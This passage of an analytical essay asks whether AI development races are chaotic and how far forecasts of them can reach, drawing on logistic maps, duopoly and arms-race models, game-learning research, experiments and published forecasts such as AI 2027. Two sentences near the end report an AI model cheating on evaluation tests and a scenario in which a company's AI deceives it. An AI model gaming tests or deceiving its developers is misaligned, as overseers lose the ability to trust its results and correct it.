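next x = x + s [r x (1 − x) − x]

Collecting the terms and rescaling gives the example map again, with an effective reaction strength of 1 + s (r − 1). With r = 4 and s = 0.5 that is 2.5, well inside the range where the race settles. A race that starts at 0.3 now moves to 0.570, 0.775, 0.736 and 0.757 on its way to 0.75. After twelve cycles, the two analysts who started 0.0001 apart would be about 0.00000003 apart, compared with 0.41 in the original map.

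At r = 4, the race settles whenever s is below two-thirds, and it becomes chaotic only if the rivals close at least about 86 per cent of the gap in a single cycle. That is hard to do when closing the gap requires construction.

### Give each developer its own number

Gradual adjustment looks like a complete cure only because one number stands for both rivals. If each developer reacts to the other, the equations become:

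next x = (1 − s) x + s r y (1 − y)

next y = (1 − s) y + s r x (1 − x)

Economists have studied this pair for about three decades as Kopel's duopoly model, in which x and y are the outputs of two competing firms. In *Stability and chaos of the duopoly model of Kopel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the model as two coupled logistic maps.

With r = 4 and s = 0.5 again, both developers can stay at 0.75. If both are 0.01 too high, both will be about 0.005 too low in the next cycle, so a shared disturbance changes sign and halves. But if one developer is at 0.76 and the other at 0.74, the leader's target is 0.7696, because its rival looks slightly weak, and the follower's is 0.7296. Each moves halfway to its target, which puts them at 0.7648 and 0.7348. The difference has grown from 0.02 to 0.03, and it keeps growing by half in each cycle while it is small, so equal standing is unstable.

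Slower adjustment does not help with this, because each cycle multiplies a small difference by 1 + s (r − 3), which is above one for every positive s once r exceeds 3. Li and colleagues' conditions show that two unequal steady states appear at the same threshold. At r = 4, either developer can rest at 0.905, with the other at 0.345. Whether the race can settle in either state does depend on s, as the last column of the table shows.

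| Share of gap closed per cycle (s) | Effective reaction strength | Race as one number | Growth of a small difference per cycle | Unequal steady states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Chaos | × 2 | Unstable |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | Chaos | × 1.9 | Unstable |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | Two-step cycle | × 1.7 | Unstable |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Settles | × 1.5 | Unstable |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | Settles | × 1.3 | Stable |

The unequal states are stable when s is below 0.4. At s = 0.3, developers who start at 0.76 and 0.74 end at 0.905 and 0.345, and swapping their starting points swaps where they end. This is sensitivity at a boundary rather than chaos, and it means a tiny error in the starting estimates can reverse the forecast of who leads, while the forecast of their combined intensity remains correct.

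At s = 0.5 the developers can settle nowhere unless they start exactly level. In a run of 21 cycles from 0.95 and 0.35, they circle the unequal state about once every six or seven cycles. The leader moves between 0.77 and 0.97 and the follower between 0.21 and 0.54. An analyst who tested only the one-number version would have reported a race at rest. (Whether the circling is chaotic is a separate question, which needs a Lyapunov exponent.)

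Li and colleagues also proved, using exact algebra, that the model with identical firms can be chaotic. Earlier evidence had relied on computer arithmetic with rounding errors. But the proof is of Li–Yorke chaos, which requires only that some starting points produce irregular paths. The example map at r = 3.83 also meets this definition, although almost every run ends in its regular three-step cycle. For a forecaster, such a proof is weaker evidence than a positive exponent on typical runs.

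### Steps and delays that belong to the race

Shortening the time step is the right test if the step is only an approximation. But a step that represents a release cycle may reflect how rivals actually make decisions. A developer may learn what a rival's system can do only when the rival releases it, and boards approve budgets at intervals. If rivals cannot revise their plans until the next cycle, a model with shorter steps describes a different race.

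The strength of this argument depends on how much developers commit in each cycle. The example map has everyone respond fully at the same moment and then wait. In practice, developers do not all release on the same day, and they keep hiring and training between releases. That favours an effective step smaller than one full cycle, even if the cycle is real.

Delay is harder to dismiss, because it remains even when decisions are continuous. For Richardson's equations with the same delay in every term, Faria and Martynyuk calculated the longest delay at which the race still settles:

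critical delay = π / (4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)], where D = ab − kl

In the worked example, a = 2, b = 1, k = 3 and l = 0.25, so D is 1.25, the square root is 2, and the critical delay is π/5, or about 0.63. If the coefficients are yearly rates, that is seven and a half months. At this delay, the swings have a period of four delays, about two and a half years, so each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

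An earlier analysis by Hill put the limit three times higher, at about 1.88 in this example. With a delay of one year, Hill's formula predicts that the race will settle, while the corrected formula gives growing swings.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. This depends on their assumption that each country is late in responding to its own arms burden as well as to its rival's arms. If a country instead responds to its own burden immediately and is late only in reacting to its rival, no delay, however long, can destabilise a steady state in which ab (the product of the two restraint coefficients) is greater than kl (the product of the two reaction coefficients). Swings could grow only if the delayed reactions outweighed the immediate restraint, and kl is too small for that. The analyst therefore has to ask which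 information is late, as well as how late it is, because a developer usually knows its own costs sooner than its competitor's plans.

With nonlinear hostility added to the model, Faria and Martynyuk find two outcomes just past the critical delay, neither of them chaotic. If hostility levels off as arsenals grow, the race can enter a stable cycle. If hostility accelerates, a small disturbance can send the race into runaway escalation. They call the cyclical case "controlled chaos", but it is a regular cycle that a forecaster could follow. Longer delays in nonlinear models can produce real chaos, though their analysis does not show it for this model.

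### Rivals who learn

Research on how players learn gives better evidence that chaos can persist without artificial time steps. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studies players who keep a score for each available action. After each round, they update the scores according to what each action would have earned, then favour the actions with high scores. The payoffs are drawn at random and then held fixed. The paper analyses the limit in which learning is continuous, so the chaos it finds does not depend on a time step.

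The chaos does depend on having many variables. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos in continuous systems with at most two variables, but three players with 20 actions each need 57 independent numbers. When the players' interests conflict, the range of settings in which learning fails to settle grows roughly as √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players. By that formula, going from 5 players to 17 doubles the range. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, learning settles as long as the players gradually forget the past. With three or more players, chaos appears over a range of forgetting rates. The shorter the players' memories, the more likely the game is to settle rather than become chaotic.

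A race among several AI developers, each with many possible strategies, resembles these games more than it resembles the example map. But unlike the payoffs in these games, AI developers' payoffs are neither random nor fixed, since every new capability changes the value of the next move. And where players' interests coincide, as they might over avoiding a disaster, the same learning process leads to one of several steady states instead of chaos. The theory also assumes very many actions, but the simulations that tested it were small, with only four actions per player when there were five players.

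Chaos in smaller games is less robust. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found chaos with just two players and two options each. It arises in games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. For example, an attacker chooses between two targets while a defender chooses which one to guard. Because two probabilities describe the whole game, the theorem rules out chaos if learning is continuous and smooth. The chaos must therefore come from players changing their minds too much between rounds.

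The paper's stability condition also supports this. In the simplest game of this type, with the forgetting rate and the sensitivity to payoffs both at 0.8, play no longer settles when the strength of the incentives exceeds 1.22. Cutting both settings to 0.08, so that play changes less each round, raises that limit to 4.90.

Games with more options often fail to settle for a different reason. If each player keeps making the best reply to the other's last move, they may repeat the same sequence of moves in a cycle. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, counted how often random two-player games contain such cycles. With 10 moves per player and strongly opposed interests (a payoff correlation of −0.7), only 2.7 per cent of games had no cycles. The share of cycles in a game was also a good predictor of whether play would fail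 to settle under six more realistic learning rules.

These figures overstate how often chaos occurs, because regular cycles also count as failure to settle. The paper adds that real games may be unlike random ones, and compares them to ecosystems. May, who also studied the logistic map, showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Yet many real ones have lasted a long time, and ecologists are still working out why. Institutions and contracts may similarly stabilise AI competition, but someone would have to show that they do.

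### A cybersecurity race that settles

*The Adversarial Discount* is the clearest counterexample among recent AI race models. In its model, the attacker's investment in AI strengthens attacks and also reduces the value of the defences already deployed. Investment stays within bounds, even though each new defence gives the attacker more to erode, because neither side will ever spend more than it stands to gain or lose.

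In continuous time, each side moves towards its best response to the other, closing its own gap at a steady rate. Any small patch of starting points on the plane of the two investments therefore shrinks as the race goes on. Cycles are impossible because the area inside a repeating cycle would have to stay the same size. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos, and if there is only one equilibrium, the race must go there. The same argument applies to the two-developer model above and to Saperstein's two-country map if the rivals adjust continuously, so the chaos in that map depends on its discrete time steps.

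The race also settled in simulations with small discrete steps, in which each side closed 15% of its gap at each step. This held across a wide range of settings, including attacker gains from one-eighth to three times the defender's loss. If each step were a release cycle and there were two a year, each side would take about two years to close half of a gap. That may be slow for software but reasonable for staff and infrastructure.

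The paper's formula for the largest safe share sets the limit too high when the attacker retreats as the defender invests more, which the model allows. The formula works when both sides respond in the same direction. Suppose that one more unit of attack raises the defender's target by two units, and one more unit of defence lowers the attacker's target by two. The formula then allows any share up to 0.67, but the race spirals outwards above 0.4. The simulated share of 0.15 is safe in either case.

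The result is also limited to one attacker and one defender. If AI erodes defences fast enough, there may be several equilibria, and the starting point can then matter again. When the erosion is steep, the model settles with both sides investing heavily, which could be above any danger threshold a policy maker had set.

### Noise and foresight

Real races also contain accidents and rivals who think ahead. Accidents add noise, but noise does not generally remove chaos. When Pangallo and colleagues let players in their two-option games learn from single, randomly chosen moves, the Lyapunov exponent stayed positive at low rates of forgetting. The noise did blur the fine alternation between chaos and regular windows. A forecaster should therefore not count on a narrow regular window, such as the one around r = 3.83 in the example map, because a small shock to the reaction strength would be enough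 to push the race out of it.

Foresight is a more serious objection to the example map. At r = 4, a developer who knew the map would see each collapse coming and hold back, so the map would no longer describe the race. But forecasting takes resources, and several rivals who forecast one another can create new complications. In the larger games that Pangallo and colleagues simulated, one of the six learning rules had players predict the opponent's next move and try to pre-empt it. Circles of best replies still predicted when those players would fail to settle.

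## Compare the model with how rivals behave

A race model can be chaotic with realistic time steps and plausible settings and still not resemble any real race. Evidence that a real race is chaotic could come from measurements showing that rivals' reactions are as steep as the model requires for chaos, or from a long record of the race that passes tests for chaos.

### How steep the reactions must be

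In the example map, chaos is possible only when r is above 3.57, where the slope at the steady state is −1.57. This means that a race 0.01 above its steady intensity has to fall to about 0.016 below it one release cycle later. Rivals who only return to normal after an intense cycle, or who adjust gradually, don't react strongly enough to produce chaos.

The direction of a rival's reaction matters as much as its size. If each rival's next effort depends only on the other's present effort and always rises with it, then each rival's effort two cycles from now rises with its own effort today. Every second value in the series therefore keeps rising or keeps falling. Such a race can settle, alternate between two levels or run away, but it cannot be chaotic, however steep the reactions are. Chaos also requires a range in which a more intense race leads to a less intense one.

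A race that has only risen therefore provides little evidence either way. At r = 4, a race that starts from 0.001 rises for six cycles before its first fall. In each of the first three, it multiplies by almost four, as it would with no brake.

### A race between human players

An online experiment is the closest thing to a measurement of reactions in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth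 £2, but the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

The analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In the 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

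In a further, exploratory analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (a logit coefficient of 0.863). Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it. For example, a 46 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move and a 67 per cent chance after an Unsafe one would give about this ratio, and would fit the overall 58 per cent share of Unsafe choices.

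The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The coefficient falls to 0.640 in a version that lets the effect vary with the state of the race. The type of model the researchers preregistered gives only 0.282, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent and may be a fluke (p = 0.057). The finding in the paper's title also depends on the model. Being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices when both players had just played Safe, but the coefficient has the opposite sign in the model without interactions.

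It is tempting to put the rival's effect into a race model as the reaction strength. But the coefficient describes the probability of one player's choice, while the slope of a map describes how much the intensity of the race changes. Getting from one to the other takes extra assumptions. Let x be the share of Unsafe choices across a large number of pairs, and suppose that players respond only to their rival's last move. With the chances above:

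next x = 0.46 (1 − x) + 0.67 x = 0.46 + 0.21 x

The slope is 0.21, so a disturbance shrinks to about a fifth of its size in each round and the race settles at 0.58. This is weak evidence of a calm race, because the calculation could not have shown chaos whatever the players did. Its slope is the difference between two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. A rival's last move also had only two possible values, so the data cannot show whether the reaction reverses when a race becomes very intense.

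Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating the effect as causal, because each choice reflects the whole history of the game and not just the last round. In their model, some players copy the rival's last move. If one copier starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round until the game ends, which is a two-step cycle. The participants were members of an online panel who could earn a bonus of at most £5. We may learn something from their reactions about companies deciding whether to delay a release, but nobody has measured how much.

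### Chaos in war records

In *Chaos in War*, five air force officers (Tagarev, Dolgov and colleagues, 1994) looked for chaos in records of 53 years of US defence spending, 443 weeks of US aircraft losses in Vietnam and 196 days of US Army casualties in western Europe in 1944 and 1945. They checked for several signs: an irregular series that stays within bounds, values that soon stop resembling earlier ones, and fluctuations spread over a wide band of frequencies. They found enough of these signs to conclude that chaos is present in warfare.

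However, a series of dice rolls also has all of these signs. For a more demanding test, the officers estimated a fractal dimension. This involves plotting each value against several earlier ones and measuring how fast the number of neighbouring points grows as the search radius widens. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line (dimension one) and quadruples it on a surface (dimension two). For chaotic motion, the dimension is often a fraction. As the analyst adds more earlier values to the plot, the estimate keeps rising for a random series but levels off for a chaotic one.

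All of the officers' dimension estimates levelled off. The estimated dimension was 2.9 for aircraft losses, or 3.2 for losses in the air alone. It was 1.21 for defence spending as a share of national product and 1.07 for defence spending as a share of the federal budget. But spending changes slowly in most years, so successive points trace out a curve, which has dimension one. A slow drift without chaos would give much the same spending estimates.

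The casualty figures cast more doubt on the method. The estimated dimension was 2.75 for total losses but 1.2 after the officers divided the losses by the army group's authorised strength. They had argued that multiplying the data by a constant should not change a reliable method's answer. Authorised strength is not constant, but it changes much more slowly than daily casualties, so dividing by it should not have changed the estimate so much. The officers checked their method on equations known to be chaotic, and got between 1.99 and 2.12 for one with a dimension of 2.05. But the checks they list do not include random series of the same length, which would have shown how often the method finds chaos where there is none.

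They did not estimate a Lyapunov exponent, and it might not have helped, because the usual method can give a large exponent even when no rule connects the numbers in a series. The method finds two moments at which a series had nearly the same value and measures how far apart the values are one step later. In a series of 30 random numbers between 0 and 1, a typical number's nearest neighbour is about 0.017 away, but the numbers that come next in the series differ by about 0.33 on average. The gap seems to grow twentyfold in one step, which gives an "exponent" of about 3, more than four times that of the example map at r = 4.

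Measurement error makes it even harder to tell chaos from noise. Faber and Koppelaar point out that if a deterministic map produced the data, plotting each value against the next gives points that lie exactly on a curve. Noise scatters the points, which makes it difficult to tell whether the underlying relationship is a curve or a straight line.

In the two analysts' table, for example, the race moves from 0.30 to 0.84. Anyone who knows the equation can recover r from those two numbers, since 0.84 / (0.30 × 0.70) = 4. If the analyst measures the first intensity as 0.35, r comes out as 3.69. If the analyst measures it as 0.25, r comes out as 4.48, which is above the map's upper limit of 4. Measurement errors distort r more near the ceiling. The race later falls from 0.994 to 0.0225, and an analyst who measures the 0.994 as 0.95 gets an r of 0.47, which makes a chaotic race appear to be dying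 out. Averaging over many cycles would reduce these errors, but only after many cycles have occurred.

### What thirty release cycles can show

At two release cycles a year, 15 years of AI competition would provide 30 observations. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, gave a rule for how much one can learn from a series of a given length. Suppose that the points form a cloud of dimension D, and that the analyst needs to compare distances across at least a factor of ten. Only about one pair of points in 10^D is closer together than a tenth of the cloud's width. N observations make roughly N²/2 pairs, so to find even one close pair, N² has to be about as large as 10^D. Ignoring the factor of two, this means:

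largest dimension that N observations can show = 2 log₁₀ N

An exponent takes more data, because every observation needs a close neighbour of its own. That halves the limit to log₁₀ N.

For 30 release cycles, the limits are 2.95 for a dimension and 1.48 for an exponent. An analyst who estimated a dimension of 2.9 from 30 cycles would learn nothing about the race, because even a random series of that length could not give a much higher estimate.

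| Dimension of the race | Fewest observations to estimate the dimension | Fewest observations to estimate the exponent | Years needed for the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 32 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 316 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The example map has dimension one at r = 4, so 30 perfect observations would be enough. A race between several developers, each with its own money, chips and staff, could easily have a higher dimension. These minimums also assume exact data. Tagarev and colleagues note that researchers who estimate exponents from "short" series usually work with about 2,000 points. The officers had also hoped to test a computer wargame, but gave up because it would have produced a data set of at most 30 points, "far too small to test for chaos".

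By this rule, their 443-week Vietnam series is long enough to estimate the dimensions they reported, but estimating a Lyapunov exponent would require about 800 weeks if the dimension were 2.9.

Measuring more often does not solve the problem, because ten readings within one release cycle mostly repeat the same information. The analyst needs to see the race return to a similar state many times while the settings stay the same. Over 15 years, new laws, new chips and new competitors would probably change the reaction strength, and the record would then mix several regimes.

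### When the model fits badly

If a series is too short to test for chaos, an analyst can still check whether the race model fits what rivals did. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues checked it against the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and about three years on either side. They took events from GDELT, a database of coded news reports, and scored each hostile or friendly act on a standard scale from −10 to 10. They used a country's daily total to measure how much it was escalating and its running total to measure its accumulated hostility.

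According to Richardson's equations, a country's escalation should increase with the other side's level of hostility (reaction) and decrease with its own (restraint). Beckmann and colleagues tested for Granger causality, meaning whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. The other country's accumulated hostility helped predict a country's escalation before, during and after the war, but the country's own accumulated hostility did not help in any of the three periods. The data thus support the reaction terms but not the restraint terms.

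That matters because Richardson's equations cannot settle without restraint, and the example map cannot be chaotic without its brake.

The test may measure hostility poorly, because its running total starts at an arbitrary zero and does not fade with time, although Beckmann and colleagues think it more likely that the model is wrong. They also found that escalation during the war came in three extreme peaks, each matching a major campaign, and that the rainy season held up motorised troops. Richardson's equations include neither campaigns nor weather. Beckmann and colleagues say that their criticism may not apply to arms races, for which Richardson designed the model.

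Beckmann and colleagues also simulated an extended model with three parties. Each party has a separate attitude to each of the others and reacts to changes in their hostility instead of its level. With coefficients drawn at random, only 13 of 100 runs in a typical set converged within 100 steps. The extended equations are still linear, so the other 87 runs were oscillating, growing or converging slowly, not chaotic. The 13 per cent figure depends on the range of the random coefficients, which did not come from data on any conflict.

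A race model that fits poorly is weak evidence for either side of the argument about forecasting. If a critic rejects a forecast of escalation because a model is chaotic at r = 3.8, but that model describes past races no better than a simple trend does, its chaos is weak evidence that the real race is unpredictable. Likewise, a forecaster who expects AI competition to calm down cannot rely on an equally untested model that settles. Both would first have to show that their model has made correct predictions.

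Even a good fit would not explain why rivals react as they do. Faber and Koppelaar note that the same positive coefficients in Richardson's model fit two theories: that each nation wants to dominate the other, or that each only wants to avoid being dominated. The difference matters if conditions change. Suppose inspections show each side that the other is holding back. Rivals who fear domination should then react less strongly, while rivals who want to dominate may see an opportunity. Reaction strengths estimated before the inspections would not show which response to expect.

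### Chaos in flour beetles

Biologists have managed to predict chaos with a simple model and then produce it. In 1997 Robert Costantino and three colleagues published an experiment on flour beetles, which eat their own young: larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults eat pupae. A crowded population therefore holds back its own growth, much as the brake does in the example map. The model has three equations, with one step every two weeks:

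next L = b A exp(−uL − vA)

next P = (1 − m) L

next A = P exp(−cA) + (1 − d) A

L, P and A are the numbers of larvae, pupae and adults, b is the number of new larvae per adult, and m and d are the death rates of larvae and adults. The exponential terms give the share of eggs or pupae that are not eaten.

The team set the adult death rate d at 96 per cent and gave c, the strength of the adults' effect on pupae, seven different values by adding or removing adults at every count. With ten adults present, a pupa's chance of survival is 61 per cent if c is 0.05 but only 3 per cent if c is 0.35. Based on earlier experiments, the team could predict that the population would be steady when c was 0, follow regular or quasi-periodic cycles at low values above 0, become chaotic at 0.25 and 0.35, and repeat a three-step cycle at 1.

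Twenty-four populations lived in half-pint milk bottles for 80 weeks, three at each setting and three left untouched. They behaved largely as the model predicted. At c = 1 the number of larvae went from high to low to low and back to high. At the chaotic settings the counts scattered around the irregular shapes predicted by the model, and the fitted model had a positive Lyapunov exponent.

Each population provided only 40 counts, hardly more than 30 release cycles would provide. The result was convincing despite the short series because the team changed one setting and the regime changed as predicted in several populations at once.

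*Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* objects to this result because exponents from a fitted model depend heavily on the choice of model. The chaos was also artificial, since the beetle populations left alone settled down. Whether flour beetles are naturally chaotic remains an open question, according to Brozak, Peralta and colleagues (2024) in *Dynamics of an LPAA Model for Tribolium Growth*.

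An AI race lacks nearly everything that made the beetle test possible:

| What the test needed | Flour beetles | AI races |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable state | A full count every two weeks | No agreed measure of intensity, and much secrecy |
| Constant conditions | Same food and temperature, with adults from stock cultures to prevent evolution | New technology, laws and competitors in almost every cycle |
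| Repetition | 24 populations | One race |
| Control of the settings | The team set death and survival rates by hand | Nobody can set the reaction strength |
| A model that already worked | Equations fitted to earlier experiments | No race model with a record of successful predictions |
| Subjects unaware of the forecast | Beetles | Developers and governments, who may act on it |

A laboratory game could make up for some of this. If players chose an effort between 0 and 100 against a computer rival whose effort was set at random, their choices would trace a whole reaction curve. Researchers could then see how steep the curve is and whether it turns down when the rival's effort is very high. To learn about real developers, they would have to compare companies' spending and release plans shortly before and after a rival's launch. Thirty cycles might be enough to tell whether companies usually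 speed up or slow down in response, which is much easier to establish than whether the race is chaotic.

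## Work out how far ahead a forecast can reach

How long a forecast of a chaotic race stays useful depends on the initial error, the largest tolerable error and the Lyapunov exponent.

### The horizon formula

Each release cycle multiplies a small error by exp(λ) on average, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. After n cycles the error is therefore about exp(λn) times its original size. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error and solving for n gives the forecast horizon:

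forecast horizon = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / λ

In the example map at r = 4, λ is ln 2, so the formula gives the number of times the initial error can double before it reaches the limit. With a limit of 0.4, an error of 0.0001 can double 12 times, which is why the two analysts' runs no longer resembled each other by cycle 12. An error of 0.05 can double only three times.

An error limit of 0.4 is generous. Two cycles picked at random from a long run at r = 4 differ in intensity by about 0.4 on average, so a forecast with that error is no better than naming the intensity of a randomly chosen past cycle. A user who needs an answer to within 0.1 can forecast two fewer cycles ahead.

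| Initial error | Horizon at r = 4 (cycles) | Horizon at r = 3.7 (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.0001 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.0000001 | 22 | 43 |

At r = 4, making the first estimate a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 10 cycles, however accurate the estimate was before. This is because the error doubles about once per cycle, and a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. At r = 3.7 the exponent is about half as large, so forecasts can reach about twice as far. If the exponent is negative, errors in the starting point don't limit how far ahead a forecast can reach.

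The formula describes an average, and individual runs depart from it. For example, runs that start at 0.30 and 0.35 are 0.11 apart in cycle 3 and 0.40 apart in cycle 4. The formula also assumes that the analyst has the right equation and value of r.

### From release cycles to months

The research group Epoch AI lists the release dates of leading models. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, at intervals of four, seven and eleven weeks. Anthropic released four Opus models between February and July, at intervals of ten, six and eight weeks. Both companies averaged about two months between releases. But many of these releases are updates rather than new generations, and Anthropic took 14 months to get from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.

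| What counts as one cycle | Length | 3 cycles | 12 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update, such as GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | About 2 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Two releases a year | 6 months | 18 months | 6 years |
| A full generation, such as Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 14 months | 3.5 years | 14 years |

The choice of cycle length also determines how fast the model lets the race change. With r = 4 and a two-month cycle, a quiet race would nearly quadruple in intensity in two months, and an intense one could collapse just as quickly. Developers can't build or abandon data centres that fast, and if they adjust more gradually, the race may settle. The six-month horizon in the first row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that developers adjust fully within each very short cycle.

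### What outsiders can measure

The formula also needs an initial error, but nobody publishes a measure of race intensity. The nearest substitute is capability, which Epoch AI measures by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers more than five months of progress.

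The leading American developers are closer together than that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the lead among them at no more than two months, so outsiders often can't tell from the index who is ahead. The gap between the United States and China is larger but not much clearer. The blog version of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update puts it at about seven months, while the forum version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, puts it at about four. Both figures come from Epoch's index. The forum version adds that four months is probably too short, since China did not seem to have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

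These scores also leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release date. It never released the later Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so nobody could evaluate it independently, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to participants in trusted-access programmes. Public models can also be hard to measure. The evaluation group METR could not measure one new OpenAI model in mid-2026 because it cheated so much on the tests, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

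Intelligence agencies may see more than the public does, but they can miss a lot. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years.

Epoch's index allows a rough estimate of the horizon. Its best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026. If that rise is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an error of three points becomes about 0.06. In a race as chaotic as the example map at r = 4, an error of that size limits the forecast to a little under three cycles. The true error in race intensity is probably larger, because capability is only one part of it and the newest models are missing from the index.

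### What the forecast is about

The horizon formula applies to the exact path, meaning the intensity in each cycle. Many users of forecasts need to know something else.

| What the forecaster predicts | An example from the map at r = 4 | Does the horizon limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact path | The intensity in cycle 12 | Yes |
| The date of an event | The next cycle in which the race passes 0.95 | Yes, if the date lies beyond the horizon |
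| Whether an event ever happens | Whether the race ever passes 0.95 | Often not |
| A frequency | The share of cycles above 0.95 | Not if the rules and settings stay the same |
| A trend | Whether the average intensity is rising over many cycles | Not directly, but a change of settings can break it |
| The effect of a policy | What a lower reaction strength does to the highest peaks | Not if the effect is the same from every starting point |

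The two analysts' runs show how a date becomes unpredictable. Suppose the danger line is at 0.95. Both runs first cross it in cycle 3 and cross it again in cycle 9. The third crossing comes in cycle 13 in one run and cycle 14 in the other, still close enough for most purposes. But the first run crosses again in cycle 17, while the second falls almost to zero and is still below the line in cycle 25.

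The effect of a policy can be much easier to predict. If the rivals cut the reaction strength from 4 to 2.8, the intensity cannot exceed 0.7 from the next cycle on. An analyst can predict this limit without knowing the current intensity, because x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter.

### Published forecasts of an AI race

The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, comes closest to predicting an exact path. It describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races its Chinese rival DeepCent to build superhuman AI. The writers aimed for predictive accuracy, although they presented the story as one of many possible futures. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

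They also said their confidence dropped after 2026. Up to the end of that year, they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research in the scenario, and they thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than they described. This uncertainty is about how strong the feedback will be, which makes it different from a forecast horizon caused by chaos. Even a perfect measurement of the starting point would not remove it.

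*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge at a single decision. OpenBrain finds frightening but speculative evidence that its AI is deceiving it, while China is only a few months behind. The company can continue or go back to a less capable model. Slightly stronger evidence might change the decision. This is sensitivity at a boundary between two outcomes, and the horizon formula does not apply to it.

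So far, the trends in the scenario have held up better than its account of how rivals behave. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, but the best score on a well-known coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the forecast of 85. By August the estimated pace was 70 to 90 per cent. But the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and the real lead was much smaller. In the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to one giant site. As far as the forecasters could tell in August, nothing like that had happened.

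One decision that did not come on schedule is hardly evidence of chaos, but it is a bad sign for escalation forecasts in particular, because they depend on how a rival reacts.

The same group also forecasts the date an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A revision of that size shows that the date was very uncertain, but not that the process is chaotic.

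In the simplest version of the group's August model, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI makes coding only 1.5 times as fast today, the gain is half as large and the forecast date is one doubling, or five months, later. That delay stays the same however far ahead the forecast reaches, while the effect of a different doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait here would be 15 months instead of 21.

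These dates now also leave out much of the race. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. That is a reasonable way to study the technology, but a policy maker can't learn from it whether rivals will choose to go that fast.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) deals with those choices. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely.

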